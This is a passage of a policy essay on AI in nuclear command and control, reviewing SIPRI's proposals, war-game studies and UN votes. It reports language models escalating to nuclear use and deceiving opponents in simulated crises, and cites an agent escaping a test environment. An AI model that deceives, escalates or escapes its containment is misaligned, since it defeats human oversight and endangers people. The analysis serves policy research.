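Time pressure would remain a problem even with a fully transparent model, because a person may understand how a system works and still be unable to check its output in two minutes. AI could help by detecting an attack sooner, as Su, Wan and colleagues acknowledge, but only if the military gave the extra minutes to the people checking the warning. If commanders used that time to prepare a faster launch, the leader would have no more time than before.

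Chernavskikh and Palayer also distinguish between puzzles, which more data can solve, and mysteries, such as another government's intentions. Software can calculate where a missile will land because its flight follows physical laws. It has much less evidence for judging whether the launch was deliberate, or whether the enemy wants to stop. In a crisis the leader needs answers to both kinds of question, and a single briefing that presents both answers confidently can make them look equally well supported.

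This argument is plausible, and armed forces have long known about automation bias, but Chernavskikh and Palayer cite no experiment in which officers judged nuclear warnings with and without modern AI. Such an experiment seems feasible, and it would provide more evidence about human control than another declaration would.

### What Petrov's decision shows

Chernavskikh and Palayer use Stanislav Petrov's refusal to report the false alarm of 1983 as evidence of how valuable human judgement can be. The case also shows that this judgement may be needed before the launch decision, since Petrov assessed warnings and had no authority to launch missiles. If software had sent the alarm straight to the Soviet leadership, humans would still have made the launch decision, so a promise of human control over only that decision would not have protected Petrov's role.

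Petrov's decision is only one case, and it can't show how often officers would make the right choice. The Soviet Union might not have launched even if he had reported an attack. An officer with the same instinct to doubt might also dismiss a warning of a real attack. And a model that had made correct classifications for years would be harder to overrule than the system Petrov was judging, which people had reason to distrust.

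Chernavskikh and Palayer say that AI, at least for now, lacks the ability to exercise doubt. Current models can state how confident they are in a forecast, so the claim is too strong if it means that they cannot express uncertainty. It is harder to tell whether a model's confidence is accurate in a situation unlike those in its training data, and whether it would hold back an alarm for the right reasons.

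### One leader or several

The rules for authorizing a launch determine how many people could stop a mistaken one. In the United States, the president decides alone. Senior officials and commanders can object if the president trusts a faulty warning, but they have no formal veto. India's rules, which it published in 2003, give the power to a Political Council chaired by the prime minister, while a separate Executive Council supplies information and carries out the Political Council's orders.

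Chernavskikh and Palayer think several layers of human authorization could reduce the risk from technical failures and bias. This is probably right, but the benefit depends on where people get their information. Five council members who read the same AI-written summary may all make the same mistake, so one officer with access to a separate radar could be a better safeguard than all five. Collective decisions also take time, so they are better suited to a state that can absorb an attack before retaliating than to one that plans to launch on warning.

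### A definition from research on conventional weapons

The AutoPractices Project's toolkit *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), published by the University of Southern Denmark in collaboration with SIPRI, sets a more demanding standard than having a human in the loop. It defines human agency as the ability to understand a system and reasonably foresee its effects, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that can change how the system is used. The leader in the example above could act, but had little time to deliberate and did not understand the model.

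The toolkit applies this standard from the first plans for a system to its retirement. It recommends setting limits on a system's uses before development starts, keeping developers and users in contact, and training everyone involved. For a warning system, people would make some of the most important decisions years before an alarm, when they decide what the model may classify and how officers will check it.

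Alexander Blanchard, a senior researcher at SIPRI, was on the project's research team. Anna Nadibaidze and Ingvild Bode prepared the text, with input from the team and 49 outside participants. SIPRI says that Blanchard contributed significantly to an earlier stage of the project, the *Map of Practices* of September 2025, and that he presented the toolkit at a summit panel on human agency. He also wrote a 2025 preprint with Nadibaidze and Bode on the shift from "human control" to "human agency" in the debate about military AI.

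The toolkit's summary and main recommendations deal with the use of force in general, and none of this work is specifically about nuclear weapons. SIPRI lists two reports that Blanchard co-wrote in 2025, one on policy for autonomous weapons and one comparing those weapons with AI decision support in targeting. He did not co-write any of SIPRI's five main papers on AI and nuclear weapons since 2024, so his work is best treated as a source of ideas that others could apply to nuclear decisions.

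### Language models in simulated crises

Software's recommendations matter a great deal if leaders tend to accept them. Chernavskikh and Palayer write that a 2024 study of fictional nuclear crises found language models often chose more escalatory options than human participants, but the study they cite had no human participants.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which eight imaginary nations interacted for 14 turns, each representing a day. In each simulation, copies of one language model ran all eight nations. On each turn the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios: a neutral start, an earlier invasion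 and an earlier cyberattack.

All five models escalated to some extent, often suddenly, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 turns. They differed greatly in how often they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 not trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, used them in about 7 per cent of its actions. Its stated reason for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in roughly 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used them.

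Rivera and colleagues compare models with humans only by citing other researchers' work, including war games in which people tended to be more cautious. The mistake may have come from those citations, or from confusion with a different 2024 study, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. According to Payne, the models in that study were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. SIPRI's claim therefore has some support, but from a study it did not cite. The October 2025 report contains a similar mistake, referring to "multiple studies and war games" on escalation but citing only Rivera and colleagues.

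Payne's own simulation used the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only the side whose action was replaced was told it was an accident.

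The models reasoned in much more detail than the older ones and tried to deceive each other, but they were not reliably more cautious. Payne found that the taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop the models from escalating to nuclear use, although all-out strategic attacks were rare. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw.

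Deadlines seem to have made a big difference. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75 per cent of those with one, while Claude won every game without a deadline and a third of those with one. Payne also describes a model that seemed passive in open-ended games but would use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. The scenarios differed in other ways, so time pressure may not be the only cause. But a government that tested an AI adviser only in exercises without deadlines could badly misjudge how it would behave in a crisis.

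In both simulations the models made the decisions themselves, so neither measured how a human leader would respond to their advice. The results also depend heavily on the rules and instructions. All of Payne's games ended with a winner, which may have encouraged the models to play for victory in a way that an adviser with other instructions would not. These experiments are a good reason to distrust a model's advice in a nuclear crisis, but they can't be used to estimate how often such advice would lead to war.

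### Two objections to the principle

Some officials of non-nuclear-armed states worry that a promise of human control could legitimize nuclear use, as long as a human orders it. The 2022 wording gives some grounds for this worry because it refers to "sovereign decisions" to use nuclear weapons as if these were an ordinary right of states. It also does not protect against a leader who deliberately starts a nuclear war.

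A rule against letting machines launch nuclear weapons does not imply that humans may launch them, and governments could state this in the document that sets out the rule. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers it "extremely doubtful" that anyone could ever use nuclear weapons in accordance with the laws of war, and keeping a human in charge does not change that. Most of the countries that endorsed the REAIM Blueprint have no nuclear weapons. Some of them rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection, but many evidently thought the benefit of requiring human control was worth the risk of seeming to accept nuclear use by humans.

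Saltini and Pan, whom Su, Wan and colleagues quote, object that commitments to human control provide "little more than an illusion of safety" unless benchmarks and governance frameworks accompany them. Su, Wan and colleagues largely agree that principles need practical measures. Even a bare promise has some value, because a government that kept it could not build a system that launches weapons automatically when its sensors report an attack. But the promise would do little to help officers who have two minutes to check a warning. They would need a second source of information, training in how the AI model fails, and permission to say that they are not sure.

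## SIPRI's options for governing AI in nuclear forces

In two papers published in 2025, SIPRI researchers looked for measures that governments could add to a promise of human control, since such a promise does not give officers a second sensor or more time. In the first, from March, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan borrowed from five texts on military AI in general because no framework dealt only with AI in nuclear weapons. Of these texts, the US-led declaration had the support of 58 states in late 2024, and the REAIM Blueprint had the support of more than 60.

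### Borrowing from military AI

Awareness-raising measures include talks between governments and red lines that they promise not to cross. In its 2021 position paper, for example, China proposed that states never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. Other red lines rest on international law, which makes them nearly useless for nuclear weapons, since it is hard to imagine a nuclear strike that would comply with it. SIPRI's researchers would prefer red lines that limit how far states can integrate advanced AI into their nuclear forces.

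Responsibility measures should be easier to transfer because a government can adopt them alone. States that endorsed the US-led declaration agreed that senior officials should oversee military AI with serious consequences, and that both the people who approve its use and those who operate it need training. But nuclear-armed states authorize launches in different ways and disclose little about the process, so outsiders can rarely tell who is responsible for what.

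Safety measures, such as testing a system throughout its life, face bigger problems. In civilian nuclear power, the International Atomic Energy Agency sets safety standards and countries review one another's work. Nuclear-armed states can't simply copy this, because the NPT limits what they may share about their weapons. Audits of training data would have to take place within one country, or at most between close partners such as Britain and the United States, which have had a nuclear defence agreement since 1958. Inspectors also rely on physical evidence, and a software update leaves much less of it than a new enrichment plant. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan see a partial model in a partnership that the United States launched in 2014, in which 30 countries and the European Union study how to verify disarmament despite barriers to sharing information.

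Security measures protect AI systems from attack and keep them away from terrorists and other irresponsible users. The UN Security Council set a precedent in 2004, when it obliged all states to stop non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Export controls already cover some of the hardware and software behind AI. They work less well for AI models, because someone can copy a model and send it abroad electronically.

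### Why an agreement would be hard to write and check

Governments don't share a definition of AI, and limits based on technical features can quickly go out of date. A cap on model size, for instance, would become less effective each year as developers made smaller models more capable. General-purpose models also have too many uses for one rule to fit them all. In 2024 China's army adapted a public language model from the American company Meta for intelligence analysis, and a rule suited to that use might make no sense for a warning system.

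Su, Chernavskikh and Wan suggest two tiers of rules to address this problem. All nuclear-armed states would accept a general principle, such as human control over nuclear decisions. They would then add narrow red lines for particular systems and update them as technology changed. This seems sensible because negotiators could agree, for example, that no software may confirm a missile attack without a human check, and that limit would apply whether the software was rule-based or learned from data.

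It is harder to design measures that avoid the political obstacles. A state that thinks it is falling behind may accept the risks of AI to strengthen its deterrent. Russia was reportedly reluctant to negotiate a joint commitment to human control among the five NPT nuclear weapon states, and the five have made little progress together on any issue since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Some non-nuclear-armed states dislike the idea of "risk reduction" because they think it makes possessing nuclear weapons look normal. The researchers conclude that, for now, nuclear-armed states will accept only measures that guard against accidents and misunderstandings and leave their forces and strategies unchanged.

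Even a signed agreement would be difficult to verify. A missile looks the same with or without a learned model in its guidance system. An inspector who could read the code would still have to work out how much its output had influenced an officer's decision. According to the March paper, verification would require a level of access that is practically impossible, even between cooperating states.

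For that reason, the researchers propose confidence-building measures instead, starting among like-minded states. Australia, Britain and the United States could agree on how to test military AI, and later share the results of simulated attacks on their models. States could also agree not to poison data that other countries' safety depends on. Agreement is easiest among allies, but they have little reason to fear a nuclear attack from one another, so shared testing procedures would do much more for stability if rivals adopted them too.

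### Destabilizing functions and national standards

In October, Su, Wan and colleagues made more specific proposals. Nuclear-armed states could tell one another which features of AI they find destabilizing, then consider how these might cause problems in each function, such as warning, targeting or decision support. A UN study could collect their views. States could also add AI failures to "fail-safe" reviews of their nuclear forces, like the one the United States conducted in 2022.

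The main obstacle is that states reveal their weaknesses when they disclose their fears. A government that admits it is worried about software for tracking mobile launchers also shows its rivals where to invest. States could probably still talk in general terms, since everyone already knows that launchers and submarines depend on staying hidden, but they would reach only general conclusions.

States can adopt national safety standards without a foreign partner. The October report recommends rules that cover the whole life of a nuclear weapon system and set stricter requirements for riskier uses of AI, as the European Union's AI Act does for civilian products. It is difficult to show that a system meets such a standard. For a regulator to be 95 per cent confident that a detector mistakes no more than one in 10,000 harmless events for an attack, the detector would have to classify about 30,000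 independent harmless events without error. At 1,000 events a year, that would take 30 years, so developers would have to use old recordings and simulations, which may not resemble the next crisis.

Su, Wan and colleagues also propose a shutdown mechanism. They compare it to the "kill switch" that technology companies broadly committed to at a 2024 summit in Seoul, for use if a model's risks became intolerable. Shutting down an AI adviser would do little harm. But a state that shut down its missile-warning software in a crisis would lose some of its ability to detect an attack unless it had kept an older system running. Maintaining two systems costs more, but the older one could also be used to check the newer one.

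### A ban on autonomous nuclear weapons

The boldest proposal is an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. Su, Wan and colleagues present it as an example of a "concrete and easily achievable goal", partly because nobody is thought to operate such a system yet. A page earlier, however, they make the more convincing assumption that blanket bans on capabilities are unlikely, since states want the strategic advantage.

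They add that the ban might have to cover all dual-capable platforms, which can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons. Otherwise a state could build an autonomous bomber, call it conventional and arm it with nuclear weapons later. The wider ban would close this loophole, but the United States might have to give up uncrewed flights of its B-21 bomber altogether. It could much more easily promise not to fly the B-21 uncrewed with nuclear weapons aboard, but other countries couldn't see what the aircraft was carrying.

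Russia's nuclear torpedo Poseidon is the hard case for a promise of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A human would presumably order its launch, which could satisfy the promise, but the torpedo would then have to find its own way across an ocean, where water blocks most radio signals. A ballistic missile also guides itself after launch, but its flight lasts about half an hour. A torpedo moving at 100 kilometres an hour would need 50 hours to travel 5,000 kilometres. In that time a war could end, or the government that launched the torpedo could discover that it had responded to a false alarm.

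Defining "autonomous" so that a ban covers Poseidon and little else is difficult. If the word means that a weapon navigates by itself, the ban would also cover nuclear cruise missiles, which their owners would not give up. If it means that a weapon selects its own target, Russia could reply that Poseidon is aimed at a fixed port or city. Negotiators might do better to limit how long a nuclear weapon can travel while it cannot be recalled. Since that rule would apply mainly to one Russian weapon, Russia would want something in return.

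The UN talks on conventional autonomous weapons suggest what pace to expect. They ended in November 2026, after more than a decade, with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Opposition from the United States and Russia weakened the text, and CNA's version of the same story (2026) reported that states had left open whether the future measures would be legally binding. A nuclear ban would matter only if both countries accepted it.

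### Rules of behaviour

Governments could instead regulate what armed forces do with AI near one another. The October report draws on two Soviet–US agreements that did not require either side to give up weapons. A 1972 agreement on avoiding incidents at sea banned the two navies from simulating attacks on each other's ships. A 1989 agreement covered dangerous military activities, such as harmful interference with command and control networks.

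Su, Wan and colleagues give two examples of activities to regulate, and both fit this model poorly. One is a 2023 test of Australian, British and American AI for tracking Chinese submarines by sonar. The other is a Chinese satellite photographing the American naval base at Norfolk, Virginia. They date this to May 2024, but the article they cite appeared in April 2022. A captain can see another ship's dangerous manoeuvre and complain about it, but China can't see how an allied computer processes a recording.

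Uncrewed vessels are a better subject because they can collide with other objects. China is allegedly pursuing an "Underwater Great Wall", a network whose vehicles could draw fire, expose enemy positions or ram targets. A rule on keeping a safe distance could build on the voluntary 2014 code for unplanned naval encounters in the western Pacific, which China, France, Russia and the United States have joined. Such a rule would be difficult to enforce underwater, because a missile submarine's crew could not report a drone coming too close without also revealing where the submarine had been.

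### Hotlines and declarations

The Soviet Union and the United States set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and Russia and the United States agreed on a link for cyber incidents in 2013. Su, Wan and colleagues suggest adapting these or opening new lines for military AI, particularly between India and Pakistan. Each side would need staff who could quickly find out whether their own system had malfunctioned, and would have to believe what the other side's staff reported.

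A hotline could not have helped much in the 30 to 45 seconds that Pakistan reportedly had to assess the BrahMos missile during the May 2025 conflict. It would be more useful for slower problems, such as a drone that had strayed across a border. Fake videos also spread during that conflict, and a quick official denial might stop people from mistaking one for evidence of an attack.

National declarations would be easier still. Each nuclear-armed state would describe its strategy for AI in nuclear forces and commit to using it safely, and the Security Council could then endorse the commitments. Rivals could not check these commitments, but a country's own officials and legislators could hold their government to a published policy. Endorsement would be harder because any of the five NPT nuclear weapon states could veto it.

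### Using AI to reduce nuclear risk

The last group of proposals covers helpful uses of AI. In the United States, AI already helps maintain warheads and search large amounts of data for illicit nuclear activities. The AI company Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier that flags potentially harmful conversations about nuclear technology. Su, Wan and colleagues also recommend training diplomats and military staff to recognize AI-generated content.

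Some of their examples have little to do with reducing risk, such as India's use of AI to produce missiles and overcome electronic jamming. They argue that reliable AI in such roles will strengthen strategic stability. Reliability reduces accidents, but a missile that is quicker to build and harder to jam may also worry Pakistan or China. Using AI to search for illicit nuclear activity is a stronger example, since most governments benefit when a secret weapons programme is found.

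### Why SIPRI prefers existing forums

In March 2025, SIPRI's Su, Chernavskikh and Wan thought that a separate forum on AI and nuclear weapons could be "a valuable step forwards". By October, Su, Wan and colleagues considered such a forum unrealistic, because nuclear-armed states distrust each other and differ too much in their use of military AI.

Each existing forum is limited in a different way. The NPT leaves out India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, and the five nuclear-armed states inside it may refuse limits that don't bind those four. The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under a convention on conventional arms. The REAIM summits are more open, but China did not endorse the Blueprint. The researchers also favour Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, a less familiar initiative launched by the United States that brings together officials from more than 40 states,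 including nuclear-armed states inside and outside the NPT. The researchers don't expect it to reach a consensus, but its informal meetings may allow franker talk about how a crisis could escalate.

This is a reasonable way to begin, but states can discuss a subject in several forums for years without having to decide anything.

### The General Assembly vote

The UN General Assembly, where all nine nuclear-armed states have seats, took up the subject soon after the October report. On 1 December, it adopted the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), in which it demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urged nuclear weapon states to publish policies stating that AI in these systems will not autonomously initiate decisions on nuclear use. This second request closely resembles SIPRI's proposal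 for national declarations.

The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United Nations press release lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States among the opponents, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Their reasons varied, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Russia thought nuclear weapon states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text omitted AI's possible benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan considered the resolution too narrow because it left out risks beyond command systems, a complaint that SIPRI's work on conventional weapons supports.

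Britain, France and the United States voted against a text that approvingly notes their own earlier promises of human control. They may not have abandoned those promises, since the Assembly demanded control over whole command systems, including the communications links, while the three states had promised it only for "critical" actions. Still, the vote suggests that they want to set the terms themselves.

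Two votes in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee on 6 November 2025 also lend some support to SIPRI's advice to work through forums on military AI. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, a resolution on military AI in general received 166 votes in favour, with 5 against and 5 abstentions, while one on nuclear command received 115, with 8 against and 44 abstentions.

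### The Rome Declaration

In July 2026, Nobel laureates and other experts went further, calling for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. Their declaration, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), came out of a three-day conference at the Vatican, according to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026). No government would defend reckless integration, so negotiators would have to decide which uses are reckless by going through the functions one by one, as in SIPRI's first proposal.

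The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) supports the treaty as a goal but recommends updating hotlines and exercise notifications first, much as SIPRI does. It is more precise than SIPRI about human control, saying that leaders should know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to question its assumptions and confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. It also recommends repeating fail-safe reviews as the technology changes. As a warning, it cites an OpenAI agent that had recently escaped a test environment and reached outside infrastructure. The incident did not involve nuclear systems, but it is a good reason to build barriers around a model instead of trusting assurances about its behaviour.

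The commentary also recommends "de-alerting", or lowering the readiness of nuclear weapons so that they take longer to launch. This would help officers facing a doubtful warning more than a hotline would, and it would work even if neither side could verify the other's software. But it would require the kind of change in nuclear posture that SIPRI's researchers expect governments to refuse for now.

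Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, wants military officials to report regularly on AI in nuclear operations and independent auditors to check their practices. In September, Kimball (2026) wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that nuclear weapon states had still held no sustained discussions on how to put human control into practice. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February. Regular reports would be a big step for governments that are growing more secretive about their warhead numbers.

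Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reports that the 75 states that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons held a conference in early December 2026 and called for humans to keep control of these weapons because of the risks from AI. The nuclear powers did not attend. The 75 states reject nuclear weapons altogether, so their call weakens the objection that asking for human control means accepting nuclear use.
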